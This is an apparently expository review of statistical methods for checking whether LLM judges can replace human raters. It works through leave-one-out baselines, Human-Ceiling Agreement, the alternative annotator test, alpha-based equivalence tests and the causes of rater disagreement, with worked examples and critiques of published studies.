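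A new human rater would probably also fall well short of 100% agreement with the panel on unanimous items. Nie and colleagues checked their workers with items on which more than 95% of 50 earlier raters had chosen the same label. After training, the workers matched that label about 92% of the time. Claude 3 Sonnet, the judge, matched the majority on 89% of MNLI's unanimous items. The comparison is rough, because the check items came from a different part of the data and the workers were closely monitored. Even so, the judge's shortfall is much weaker evidence against it than Elangovan and colleagues suggest.

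Some contested items still divide people when more raters label them. The original raters split 3–2 on two items from SNLI, a similar dataset. When 100 new raters labeled them, 93 chose the original minority's label on one item, and the new raters split 50–50 on the other.

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, found that texts on which two people disagree are harder for a model to label as a third person would. The three researchers and 13 language models each classified 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. A text counted as clear if two of the researchers agreed on its label and ambiguous if they disagreed, and each model was scored against the third researcher. The models' average agreement with that researcher was 0.89 on clear texts and 0.66 on ambiguous ones in the seven studies with higher human agreement, and 0.81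 and 0.65 in the other seven. If all texts were equally hard, as in the example of A and B, the models would have agreed with the third researcher equally often in both groups.

This design still has no human baseline for the ambiguous texts. When two raters give opposite answers to a yes/no question, exactly one of them agrees with the third rater, so their average agreement with the third is 50% by construction. The researchers would need a fourth rater to know whether 0.66 is better or worse than human performance.

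### Three software engineering benchmarks

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* uses such controls to test published judges. On each of three software engineering datasets, it tests the judge that the original study found best.

| Task | Items | Raters per item | Scale | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of code | 1,163 | 3 | 1–5 | GPT-4-turbo |
| Commit messages, which describe changes to code | 400 | 6 | 0–4 | GPT-4 |
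| Readability of code | 124 | 9 | 1–5 | Mistral Large |

The summaries cover two programming languages and have scores for adequacy of content, conciseness and fluency. The commit messages have scores for how well they say what changed and why. With readability, that makes nine comparisons, and the study calculates three gaps for each, all with ordinal alpha:

- The raw gap is the alpha among the raters minus the judge's alpha with their median score.
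- The matched gap replaces the alpha among the raters with a leave-one-out baseline, so that both figures involve a median.
- The pairwise gap uses no median. It is the average alpha between two raters minus the average alpha between the judge and one rater.

On readability, the judge does worse than a held-out person, scoring 0.28 against a leave-one-out baseline of 0.40, although it appears to beat the raters' score of 0.23. The pairwise figures also favour people, 0.18 to 0.11. With only 124 items, neither shortfall is statistically significant. The judge scored below the matched baseline in all nine comparisons, by 0.03 to 0.30, and the pairwise gap was significant in all but readability.

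The researchers then divided the items into groups with high, partial and low consensus, using different rules for each dataset because the panels differ. A code summary has low consensus if its three scores are all different, as they are for 3% to 12% of summaries. A commit message has low consensus if its highest and lowest scores are at least two points apart, as they are for 45% of messages on "what" and 50% on "why". Commit messages have six raters, who are more likely than three to include two whose scores are far apart, so these shares do not show that commit messages are more contentious.

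On the low-consensus "why" scores, GPT-4's alpha with the median was 0.63, while the raters' alpha with each other was 0.40. Against the leave-one-out baseline of 0.57, GPT-4's lead shrank from 0.23 to 0.06 and was no longer significant, so most of its apparent advantage came from comparing it, but not the raters, with a median. To remove the selection effect as well, the researchers split the six raters into two groups of three. They used one group's scores to identify the contested messages and the other's to compute both the median for scoring GPT-4 and the leave-one-out human baseline. GPT-4's lead, averaged over all 20 ways to choose the first group, was 0.03.

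For "what", however, GPT-4's alpha on the contested messages was 0.15, below the leave-one-out baseline of 0.34. Since the selection effect favours the judge on such items, this is good evidence that GPT-4 was worse than a person.

On contested code summaries, the judge, GPT-4-turbo, still led with a matched baseline. For content adequacy, its alpha with the median was 0.45 in Java and 0.41 in Python, compared with leave-one-out baselines of 0.02 and −0.02. The lead was 0.43 in both languages and statistically significant.

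Three raters are too few to split into two useful groups, so the researchers tested a person in the judge's place. They held out one rater, called a summary contested if the other two disagreed, and calculated the held-out rater's lead over those two. That lead was 0.48 in Java and 0.39 in Python, about the same as the model's original lead. GPT-4-turbo did worse than the person when scored on the same summaries against the same two raters, with a lead of only 0.26 in Java and 0.30 in Python.

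The selection effect also exaggerates a judge's failures on items with high consensus. Commit messages enter that group only if all six raters gave the same score, so the human alpha is 1.00 by definition. When the agreement of only five raters determined which messages were included, and the sixth was scored against them, the human alpha was 0.93 for "what" and 0.76 for "why". GPT-4 was still significantly worse. On readability, the same check cut Mistral Large's shortfall on high-consensus items from 0.27 to 0.13, and the shortfall was no longer significant.

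Only nine code snippets had low consensus on readability, and the low-consensus groups of code summaries contain 18 to 68 items each. The researchers draw no conclusion from the nine snippets and warn that their results may not hold for other tasks or other kinds of raters. They ran each judge only once on each code summary, so their confidence intervals leave out the variation between runs.

### Newer judges

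The study also tested three models much newer than the original judges, and stronger models have appeared since. The table shows each judge's alpha with the median score over all items.

| | Held-out person | Original judge | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy, Java | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Adequacy, Python | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
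| Conciseness, Java | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.24 | −0.01 |
| Conciseness, Python | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| Fluency, Java | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Fluency, Python | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Commit message, what | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Commit message, why | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Readability | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

None of the three reached the human baseline on any row, and none beat the original judge on more than four of the nine rows. On contested items such as "why", where they scored 0.50 to 0.56, they were again above the 0.40 among the raters but below the leave-one-out baseline of 0.57.

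These results probably understate the newer models. The original studies had each tried several judges, and in some cases several prompts, and reported the best combination. Chance usually inflates the score of a combination selected this way on the data used to select it. The newer models were then tested with that combination's prompt, unchanged. Alpha also penalises constant offsets, which a developer can often correct. The table is good evidence that a newer model is not automatically a better judge with an old prompt, but weak evidence about how well these models could judge code.

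CodeVisionary and SE-Jury, which combine several verdicts from the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, gave uneven results. On readability, they scored 0.52 and 0.46 respectively, both above the human baseline of 0.40. When the researchers compared the ninth rater and the judge against the same eight raters, CodeVisionary's lead was significant. This is the study's clearest case of a judge outperforming a person in a fair comparison. But CodeVisionary scored only 0.02 on the fluency of Java summaries, and SE-Jury scored −0.19 on their conciseness.

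### Human-Ceiling Agreement

Developers who want to rank many judges need a single number. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* proposes Human-Ceiling Agreement, or HCA, which compares the judge with individual raters and gives more weight to items on which they agree. It uses three average distances for each item i:

- C_i is the average distance between two raters' scores.
- D_i is the average distance between the judge's score and a rater's.
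- R_i is the average distance between a random score and a rater's, where the random scores follow the overall frequencies of the human scores.

The weight of an item is w_i = max(0, R_i − C_i), so an item counts for more when raters are much closer to one another than random scores are to them. The overall score is

HCA = Σ w_i (R_i − D_i) / Σ w_i (R_i − C_i)

A judge gets 0 if it does no better than random scoring and 1 if it is as close to the raters as they are to one another. The study's worked example has three items, scored on a scale from 1 to 5 where every score is equally common.

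| Raters' scores | C | R | Weight | Judge's score | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 4, 4, 3 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 4 | 0.33 |
| 1, 3, 5 | 2.67 | 1.73 | 0 | any | not used |

The numerator is 2.00 × (2.00 − 1.00) + 0.67 × (1.33 − 0.33), or 2.67. The denominator is 2.00 × 2.00 + 0.67 × 0.67, or 4.44. HCA is therefore 0.60, meaning the judge closes 60% of the weighted distance between random scoring and the raters.

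The third item gets no weight because its raters disagree more than random scores would. The argument is that such an item cannot be used to distinguish a good judge from a bad one, since every possible score is far from at least one rater's. In the real data, between 4% and 34% of items get no weight. The low-consensus half of the "why" scores gets 17% of the weight, and low-consensus code summaries get 1% or less.

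However, HCA can hide how a judge behaves on contested items. In the third item, a judge's HCA would be the same whether it sided with the rater who gave a 1 or the rater who gave a 5. A judge that always took the lenient side on disputed replies could get the same HCA as one that always took the strict side. If the scores were for the safety of medical advice, the developer would want to know which side the judge took. The study therefore recommends publishing HCA together with results for each consensus group.

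HCA has a second problem, which the study does not discuss. The same ratings determine both the weights and the human reference, so the selection effect returns. In the example of A and B, the replies on which they disagree get a weight of zero, so A and B never differ on the replies that count. A third person who is just as accurate would differ from them on 23.5% of those replies. A random answer would differ half the time, so the third person's HCA would be (0.50 − 0.235)/0.50, or 0.53. The bias should be smaller in larger panels and among raters who agree more. Still, a judge with an HCA of 0.57, like GPT-4-turbo on the adequacy of Java summaries, is not necessarily worse than an additional human rater. A developer can check by holding out one rater, calculating the weights from the others, and then calculating the held-out rater's HCA.

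HCA can also exceed 1, even though its name implies a ceiling. In the worked case, the judge's 4 on the second item is closer to the raters' scores on average than those scores are to one another, because it is their median. A judge that gave 5 and 4 on the first two items would have an HCA of 1.05. On readability, where raters agree only slightly more than random scores would, three judges scored above 1.

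### Testing on easy items for use on hard ones

HCA and separate results for unanimous items both give more weight to items on which people agree, where a judge's mistakes are easiest to recognise. Elangovan and colleagues argue that if clinicians are certain of a label and a judge gives a different one, the judge may have a serious fault.

*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), which studies how chatbots respond when users dispute their answers, has a fault of this kind. Its judge sorts each response into one of four categories based on what happened to the original claim. Kappa was 0.52 between the judge and an expert, and 0.54 between two experts. The paper takes this as a sign that everyone finds the categories hard to tell apart. But the judge matched the two experts on only 44.9% of the responses where they agreed with each other.

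The selection effect cannot explain that result. A judge as good as a third expert should do better on such responses than on the whole sample, as in the example of A and B (76.5% against 68%). This one did worse, since a kappa of 0.52 requires raw agreement of at least 52%. (The second expert labelled only 100 of the 320 responses, and those may have been unusual.) With the four categories merged into two (claims the chatbot kept and claims it dropped), the judge matched the experts 85.2% of the time. It could make the main distinction but apparently drew the finer ones differently, which a developer looking only at the two kappas would have missed.

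Good results on easy items are less informative when the judge will mostly grade hard ones. When a developer compares two versions of a strong chatbot, most pairs of replies may be close in quality, and people disagree on those pairs. Nakamura and colleagues found agreement rates of 0.89 on clear texts and 0.66 on ambiguous ones. At those rates, a sample with 80% clear texts would give an overall figure of 0.84, but if only 20% of the texts in actual use were clear, the figure would be 0.71.

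Items that are easy for people may be hard for an LLM judge. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) estimated how hard each summary was to rate after adjusting for its quality and the raters' severity. The remaining difficulty for people correlated only weakly with the remaining difficulty for language models. Nakamura and colleagues found more overlap: models disagreed with one another about three times as much on texts that divided the human coders. They did not adjust for quality or severity, so the two results are compatible. Disagreement between models may help a developer find contested items, but it won't reveal items on which the models make the same mistake.

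*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* advises developers to keep human review for contested items. Its results support this for "what" scores and for the adequacy of code summaries, where the judge did worse than a person on contested items. They support it less for "why" scores, where GPT-4 did about as well as an additional human rater. A single human reviewer would not settle those cases, because agreement between two people on them was low (alpha = 0.40).

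To compare a judge with a person on contested items, a developer needs ratings that were not used to identify those items. In the running example, the developer could use two of the five raters to sort the replies into clear and contested, then score both the judge and the fifth rater against the average of the other two. There are 30 ways to assign these roles, and averaging the results over all of them uses every rating. The sorting will be crude, since two people often agree or disagree by chance, but it favors neither the judge nor the fifth rater.

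## Tests for replacing a human rater with a model

A leave-one-out comparison gives a developer two numbers, one for people and one for the judge, but no rule for deciding whether the judge is good enough. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns the comparison into a statistical test with a yes-or-no answer, and recommends at least three raters and 50 to 100 items.

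### The alternative annotator test

The test holds out one rater at a time and scores each item separately. For categorical labels, the alignment score is the share of the remaining raters who gave the same label. For graded scores, it is the root mean squared distance to the remaining raters' scores, negated so that higher is better.

Suppose the developer holds out rater A, and the other four raters give a reply 3, 4, 4 and 5. The judge gives it a 4 and A gives it a 3. The judge's root-mean-square distance from the other four scores is 0.71 and A's is 1.22, so the judge wins this reply. Both distances include the same spread among the other four scores, so the score closer to their average always wins.

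Suppose that over 100 replies the judge is closer on 40, A is closer on 35, and they tie on 25. Ties count for both. The judge's advantage probability, ρ_J, is the share of replies on which it does at least as well as A, which is 0.65 here. A's advantage probability, ρ_A, is 0.60.

The judge does not have to beat A outright. Because a judge is cheaper than a person, Calderon and colleagues subtract an allowance, ε, from the human side. They recommend 0.10 when the raters are crowdworkers, 0.15 when they are skilled and 0.20 when they are experts. The null hypothesis is that ρ_J is no greater than ρ_A − ε, and a paired t-test gives

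t = (ρ_A − ρ_J − ε) / (s/√n)

Here n is the number of replies and s is the standard deviation of the reply-by-reply results, counted as 1 if A is closer, 0 for a tie and −1 if the judge is closer. In the example, s is 0.87. The verdict depends heavily on ε:

| ε | t | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.58 | 0.28 |
| 0.10 | −1.73 | 0.044 |
| 0.15 | −2.30 | 0.012 |
| 0.20 | −2.88 | 0.002 |

The developer repeats this for every rater. Five tests give five chances of a false win, so Calderon and colleagues apply the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which limits the expected share of false wins among all wins to 5%. The procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with its own threshold. For five raters, the thresholds are 0.0044, 0.0088, 0.0131, 0.0175 and 0.0219, in that order. The judge beats the last rater in the list whose p-value is at or below its threshold, and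 every rater earlier in the list.

The winning rate, ω, is the share of raters the judge beats, and the judge passes if ω is at least 0.5. If A's p-value of 0.012 is the third smallest of the five, the judge beats three raters and passes with ω = 0.6. If ε were 0.10, A's p-value would be 0.044, which is above every threshold.

### Results and later uses

Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. With plain instructions, the models passed in 25 of the 56 combinations of model and dataset they could attempt. All six passed on predicting the star ratings of restaurant reviews, but none passed on MT-Bench or SummEval. Adding four worked examples to the prompt let two models pass on SummEval.

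These results depend on ε, the allowance given to the model, as much as on the models themselves. In a separate analysis of four models, they passed on almost every dataset except SummEval when ε was above 0.3, and failed on every dataset except the restaurant ratings when it was below 0.05. Calderon and colleagues based their recommended values partly on this range, so the values separate 2024 models well but aren't based on how much harm a worse rating would do. They accept any value that a researcher can justify, and mention the consequences of mistakes as one consideration. Their rule of thumb sets the largest ε for comparisons with experts, even though mistakes are often most harmful in experts' tasks.

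Later papers have mostly used the recommended values of ε. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) had three graduate students and a Gemini 3 Flash judge choose the better of two descriptions for 50 items. The judge beat all three students at ε = 0.15, with average advantage probabilities of 0.897 for the judge and 0.885 for the students. These figures imply that judge and student tied on 78% of items, the judge was closer on 11.5%, and the student was closer on 10.3%. Without the allowance ε, a lead this small on 50 items would be indistinguishable from chance. Passing the test shows that the judge was probably not much worse than a student.

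The choice of items also limits what a test can show. In *Don't ‘Well, Actually’ Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026), three graduate students rated answers to about 150 questions and could discard any question they felt unable to evaluate. The test excluded the discarded questions, so its result applies only to questions the students felt able to evaluate.

*Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) applied the test to the grading of German students' written answers. The researchers tried about 50 combinations of model and prompt on most criteria, and at least one combination passed on 90 of the 103 criteria. Some of these passes may be luck, because the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure corrects for testing several raters but not for trying 50 combinations. Luck can't explain most of them, since 42% of all combinations passed. Still, a developer who chooses a combination this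 way should retest it on new items. The paper treats the test as a supplement to alpha because the test is recent and has little independent validation.

The test also needs each rater to rate many items. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), each of the 288 raters judged only ten pairs, too few to test any one rater usefully, so the paper reported only the judge's average advantage probability. That number is hard to interpret alone, because ties count in the judge's favour and a judge no better than a person can score well above 0.5. GPT-4o averaged 0.77 on each of two of the original datasets, but it beat three of four raters on one and none of three on the other, MT-Bench, where each rater had also rated far fewer items.

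### What the test rewards

Calderon and colleagues prove that the best possible judge under their test gives the panel's majority label or, on a graded scale, the panel's mean. Such a judge has an advantage probability of 1 against every rater. For graded scores, the proof uses the fact that the mean has the smallest total squared distance to a set of ratings. On a panel of five, rater A's rating therefore has at least as large a total squared distance to the five ratings as the mean does. A's rating is at zero distance from itself, so its total comes entirely from the other four ratings. Leaving A out cannot increase the mean's total, so the mean is at least as close to the other four ratings as A's rating is.

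Scoring the judge and the raters by their distance from the panel mean makes sense if raters differ only through random error, since the mean is then the best estimate of the true score. It makes less sense when raters disagree for a reason. If two raters give a reply a 1 and three give it a 5, the mean is 3.4. A judge that gives 3.4 beats all five raters on that reply, although none of them thinks it is mediocre.

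The same bias towards middling scores can favour a grader that gives every reply the same score over a second human rater. In the running example, one person's ratings have a variance of 1, of which 0.60 is error. Two people's ratings of the same reply differ by two independent errors, so their mean squared distance is 1.20. A grader that gives every reply the overall average has a mean squared distance from a person's ratings of only 1.00, the variance of those ratings.

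| Score given to each reply | Mean squared distance from a random person's rating |
|---|---|
| Another person's rating | 1.20 |
| The overall average, every time | 1.00 |
| Another person's rating, moved 60% towards the average | 0.84 |
| The true score | 0.60 |

If single-rater reliability is r, the distance is 2(1 − r) for another person and 1 for the constant grader, in units of the rating variance. The constant grader is closer whenever r is below 0.5, as it often is for ratings of open-ended text.

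The alternative annotator test counts wins per item instead of averaging squared distances, so this arithmetic is only a guide. But if true scores and errors follow normal distributions and there are no ties, the break-even value of r is still 0.5. With r at 0.40 and five raters, the constant grader would be closer than the held-out person on about 55% of replies. On 100 replies with ε at 0.15, that result would give a p-value of about 0.007, enough for the constant grader to beat a typical rater if its results against the other raters are similar. On a real five-point scale, ties and skewed scores would change these numbers.

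A developer can check the test by running it on a grader that always gives the average score and on one that always gives the most common score. If either passes, passing is weak evidence that the real judge can tell good replies from bad.

### The SummEval anomaly

On most datasets, the judges with the highest advantage probabilities also agreed best with people by traditional measures. The exception was SummEval, where GPT-4o correlated much better with the experts than a small Mistral model did (0.54 versus 0.12) but had a lower average advantage probability (0.48 versus 0.62). Neither model beat any of the three experts on the dataset as a whole.

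Calderon and colleagues traced most of the discrepancy to the ratings for factual consistency. The experts gave 89% of summaries a 5.

| Consistency ratings | Share of 5s | Correlation with experts | Average advantage probability | Experts beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 97% | 0.10 | 0.87 | 3 of 3 |
| Llama 3.1 | 58% | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-4o | 34% | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0 of 3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 18% | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0 of 3 |

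Among these models, the advantage probability rises with the share of 5s a model gives and is only weakly related to the correlation. Mistral tied with the experts on most summaries because both gave a 5. GPT-4o was much better at separating consistent summaries from inconsistent ones, but often gave a 4 where the experts gave a 5.

Unlike correlation, the test detects this mismatch in how judges use the scale, which Calderon and colleagues consider partly a strength. That is reasonable if the developer needs the scores themselves to be right. A developer who wants to find the few inconsistent summaries would be much better off with GPT-4o, because Mistral hardly ever gave a low score and so can't find most of them. GPT-4o's scores could probably be shifted upwards. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a judge that always answered 5 would pass the test.

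Their remedy is to weight each item by the inverse frequency of the remaining raters' majority label, so that every label counts equally. On the consistency ratings, a summary whose majority label is 5 gets a weight of about 1.1. Only 2% of summaries have a majority label of 1, and each of those gets a weight of 50. Four different labels occur, so each carries a quarter of the total weight, and a judge that always gave a 5 would match the majority on only that quarter.

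This correction greatly reduces precision. By their formula, 100 summaries with these labels have an effective sample size of about 14, and four of the summaries carry half the weight. A developer would do better to collect more low-scoring summaries for the test. Also, when all the labels are equally common, the weights are equal, so the weighting doesn't change the result for a judge that scores near the middle of the scale.

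### Why a non-significant difference is not equivalence

Developers sometimes skip formally testing whether a judge can replace a human and instead report that the two did not differ significantly. Suppose a human rater is closer to the rest of the panel on 21 of 50 replies, the judge is closer on 15, and they tie on 14. The rater leads by 12 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.32. But the 95% interval for that lead runs from −12 to 36 points, so the rater could easily be much better.

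The alternative annotator test is a non-inferiority test, which passes a judge only if the data rule out a shortfall larger than the allowance, ε. With ε at 0.15, the judge in this example would fail. An equivalence test also requires the data to rule out a large difference in the judge's favour.

A judge can fail such a test without being worse than a person. If a judge is exactly as good as rater A and ties with A on a quarter of replies, it has only about a 30% chance of reaching a p-value of 0.013 or lower on 100 replies with ε at 0.15. The developer would need more replies to tell whether the judge is bad or the sample was too small.

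### Equivalence testing with Krippendorff's alpha

*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can replace a person without changing the panel's alpha. It replaces each rater in turn with the model, calculates alpha for each mixed panel, and compares the average with alpha for the all-human panel. Two one-sided t-tests then check whether the difference is within a margin in both directions. The margin is a fraction of the difference in alpha between two separate groups of people who rated the same items.

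They applied this to GPT-4o mini on two sets of 100 items. One came from MovieLens, where people rate films from 1 to 5, and the other from PolitiFact, where crowdworkers judged whether political statements about COVID-19 were true.

| | MovieLens | PolitiFact |
|---|---|---|
| People in the panel | 19 | 43 |
| Alpha, people only | 0.199 | 0.098 |
| Alpha, one person replaced by GPT-4o mini | 0.199 | 0.100 |
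| Alpha, one person replaced by random labels | 0.164 | 0.090 |
| Margin (mean ± standard deviation over ten runs) | 0.025 ± 0.014 | 0.034 ± 0.030 |
| Larger p-value, GPT-4o mini | 0.004 | 0.155 |
| Larger p-value, random labels | 0.505 | 0.092 |

Both one-sided tests must be significant, so the larger p-value decides the result. GPT-4o mini passed on MovieLens and failed on PolitiFact. He and colleagues say the model failed because the difficulty of fact-checking made it lower the panel's agreement, but average alpha was slightly higher with the model than without it. Random labels reduced alpha by only 0.008, well within the margin, and came closer to passing than GPT-4o mini did. Replacing one person in a panel of 43 changes too few labels for alpha to reveal much about the replacement.

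The failure is more likely due to the unstable margin, which averaged 0.034 with a standard deviation almost as large. When the two human groups happen to have nearly the same alpha, the margin is close to zero and even a perfect substitute would fail.

The pass on MovieLens is also weaker than its p-value of 0.004 suggests. He and colleagues estimate uncertainty by resampling the items 300 times, then treat the resulting alphas as separate observations. The spread of the resampled alphas already estimates the uncertainty, so dividing it by the square root of the number of rounds makes the result look far too precise. More resampling therefore lowers the p-value without adding any human ratings, and on MovieLens the p-values did tend to fall as the number of rounds rose.

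Even a well-run equivalence test of this kind would compare only the amount of disagreement. A model could leave alpha unchanged while making quite different mistakes from the person it replaced. It could also fail the test because it was less noisy than a person, although most developers would welcome the reduction in noise.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) also substitutes a model into the panel, but tests only for non-inferiority. For each item, it draws three human ratings at random, replaces one with the model's, and compares alpha before and after the replacement. The method doesn't require knowing who gave which rating, so it works when hundreds of people each rate a few items. It also bases its decision directly on the spread of the resampled results, which avoids the problem with the MovieLens p-value.

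By default, disagreement (1 − alpha) may rise by at most 10%. This limit is looser than it sounds because one of the three pairs of ratings is still human–human. If the humans' alpha is 0.40, the mixed panel's alpha may fall to 0.34. Given enough items, a judge with the same average score and spread as the humans can therefore pass if its agreement with them is just over 0.31.

The margin also grows as human agreement drops. By the same arithmetic, random labels fall within the margin once human alpha is below about 0.13. In simulations, Omar and colleagues found that a random judge began to pass the test when alpha was below 0.1, and they advise against using the test when alpha is below 0.2.

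Eighteen models were tested on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. They passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%) when told to reason step by step, and in 95 (47%) with the best prompt for each combination. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt. None of the newer models passed on ratings of persuasiveness or of how lonely a text's author seemed.

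### Judge's Verdict

Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, compare judges with the variation among people instead of setting a margin. Three experts and 54 models scored 1,994 answers as wrong, partly right or right, using reference answers. To qualify, a model first had to correlate with the experts' average at 0.80 or more, which 36 did. Han and colleagues then calculated the model's average kappa with the individual experts and converted it to a z-score:

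z = (κ_model − mean κ between experts) / standard deviation of κ between experts

In the paper, a model counts as "human-like" if z is between −1 and 1, and "super-consistent" if z is above 1. Of the 54 models, 23 were human-like and four were super-consistent.

Calculating kappa against individual experts avoids the inflation that comes from comparing a judge with an average. However, the standard deviation in the z-score comes from only three pairs of experts. If those three kappas happened to be almost identical, nearly every model would fall outside the human range, however many answers it had scored. The z-score also doesn't account for how precisely the study estimated each kappa.

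The published scores also don't match the formula. The experts' average kappa was 0.801, so a model with a lower kappa should have a negative z. But Qwen2.5-72B had a kappa of 0.785 and a z of 0.14. Han and colleagues say that the human average depends on which model is in the group, but their formula for it includes only pairs of experts.

The cut-off at 1 creates much of the difference between the two categories. With a cut-off of 1.5, the four super-consistent models become human-like, and the number of human-like models rises to 29. The four models' kappas were 0.804 to 0.813, at most 0.012 above the experts' average, while the human-like models had kappas as low as 0.753. Han and colleagues suggest that super-consistent models may be more reliable than people or may oversimplify hard cases, and say that they cannot determine which from their benchmark. The differences may be too small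 to need either explanation. If the experts' disagreements were random errors, a judge that made no errors would have a kappa of about 0.89 with them, so all four models were much closer to an ordinary expert than to an error-free judge.

### What "better than a human rater" means

Calderon and colleagues describe a judge that passes their test as a better alternative to recruiting another person, once its lower cost is taken into account. When ε is above zero, a judge can pass even if it is somewhat worse than the people it replaces. For a claim that a model outperforms people, they recommend setting ε to zero and using correct answers where these exist. In their simulations, a judge passed with ε at zero only if it made far fewer errors than the raters.

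The winning rate also depends on who is on the panel. On a panel of four, a judge can pass by beating two careless raters even if it loses to the two careful ones. Calderon and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report how well the raters agreed, and suggest giving more weight to raters of known quality. Without such weights, a judge that makes the same mistake as four lay raters would count as better than a pharmacist on the same panel who disagrees with them.

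Some evidence suggests that passing a replacement test can reflect real accuracy. CIFAR-10H, one of the datasets that Omar and colleagues used, contains people's labels for photographs whose correct category is known, and an average person was right 94% of the time. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least that accurate passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. But people rarely share mistakes about whether a photograph shows a cat or a truck, so agreement with them is a good guide to the right answer. They are more likely to share mistakes when they rate the helpfulness of a reply.

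## Telling rater error from an ambiguous question

A replacement test shows how well a judge's ratings match a panel's, but the result is hard to interpret without knowing why the panel's members disagree. If they were careless, the developer can train them or average more ratings. If "helpful" means different things to them, more ratings will only give a more precise average across those meanings, and the developer has to decide which meaning the judge should follow.

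### Sources of disagreement

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to write a school essay, and it replies with an outline and some advice. One rater gives the reply a 5 for helpfulness and another gives it a 2. At least six things could explain the gap.

| Source | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | The second rater meant to click 4 | Average more ratings |
| Lack of skill | The first rater missed a historical mistake in the outline | Train the raters or hire experts |
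| Use of the scale | The second rater hardly ever gives more than a 3 | Adjust for each rater's average and spread |
| Missing context | One rater assumes the user is a pupil, the other a teacher who wants a model answer | Show more of the conversation |
| Ambiguous construct | One rater takes "helpful" to mean serving the user's long-term interests, the other doing what the user asked | Define the term |
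| Difference of value | Both consider the user's interests, but one puts learning first and the other the user's freedom to choose | Probably none |

*We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (2021) sorts the causes of disagreement by whether they lie in the annotator, the data or the context. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) separates disagreement that better design would resolve from disagreement that follows people's social identities and would persist. It also notes that many cases contain both. A vague definition of "helpful", for instance, gives raters more room to apply their own values.

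### Two panels with the same alpha

Two imaginary panels show why alpha cannot identify the cause. Both answer a yes/no question, and both give each answer half the time.

In panel A, every item has a right answer, and each rater independently gets it wrong 11.3% of the time. Two raters disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens on 2 × 0.113 × 0.887, or 20%, of items.

In panel B, nobody makes mistakes, but the raters fall into two equal groups that read the question differently. The two readings give opposite answers on 40% of items. Two randomly chosen raters come from different groups half the time, so on average they also disagree on 20% of items. Chance disagreement is 50% in both panels, so alpha is 1 − 0.20/0.50, or 0.60, in both.

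| | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Reliability of a five-person average | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| One person gives the same answer twice | 80% | 100% |
| Majorities of two five-person panels agree | 98% | 80% |

A five-person majority in panel A is right about 99% of the time. In panel B, the majority label on the conflicting items depends on which camp has at least three of the five members. A new panel has an even chance of reversing all those labels, and the chance would be the same with 501 members. A judge that applied one camp's reading perfectly would match the majority on either 100% or 60% of items, depending on whom the developer recruited.

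### Repeat ratings

The simplest way to tell these panels apart is to have the same people rate some items again. If 80 of 100 repeat answers match the first ones, the 95% interval for self-agreement is roughly 71% to 87%, which rules out panel B.

Correlations can also separate inconsistency from stable personal differences in graded scores. In the running example, two people's ratings correlate at 0.40. If one person's first and second ratings of the same replies correlated at 0.70, then 0.40 of the variance would be shared between people, 0.30 would be personal but stable, and 0.30 would be inconsistency.

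Researchers rarely collect such data. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) found only 56 papers that reported repeat agreement in a computational linguistics archive of more than 80,000. They then ran their own test with four tasks of 50 items each, choosing items on which earlier annotators had disagreed. Sixteen crowdworkers labelled every item twice, two weeks apart.

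If two people had the same answer probabilities on every item, they would disagree with each other as often as each disagreed with their own earlier answers. Dividing the rate of self-disagreement by the rate of disagreement between people therefore estimates the share of disagreement between people that individual inconsistency alone would produce. The last column below shows this ratio.

| Task | Two people disagree | One person changes answer | Share due to inconsistency |
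|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 31.7% | 25.6% | 81% |
| Sentiment | 36.4% | 30.8% | 85% |
| Whether one text follows from another | 41.4% | 27.4% | 66% |
| Whether a word refers to something | 23.8% | 19.5% | 82% |
| All four | 33.3% | 25.8% | 77% |

By this estimate, stable differences between people explain only about a quarter of the disagreement. They explain less of it for offensive language and sentiment, which researchers often call subjective, than for judging whether one text follows from another. *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022) gives similar evidence from a small sample. Six annotators rated images again after five months. Their new scores correlated with their earlier ones at 0.79, while different annotators' scores correlated at 0.67. Roughly two-thirds of the variation that annotators did not share was therefore inconsistency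 within individual annotators.

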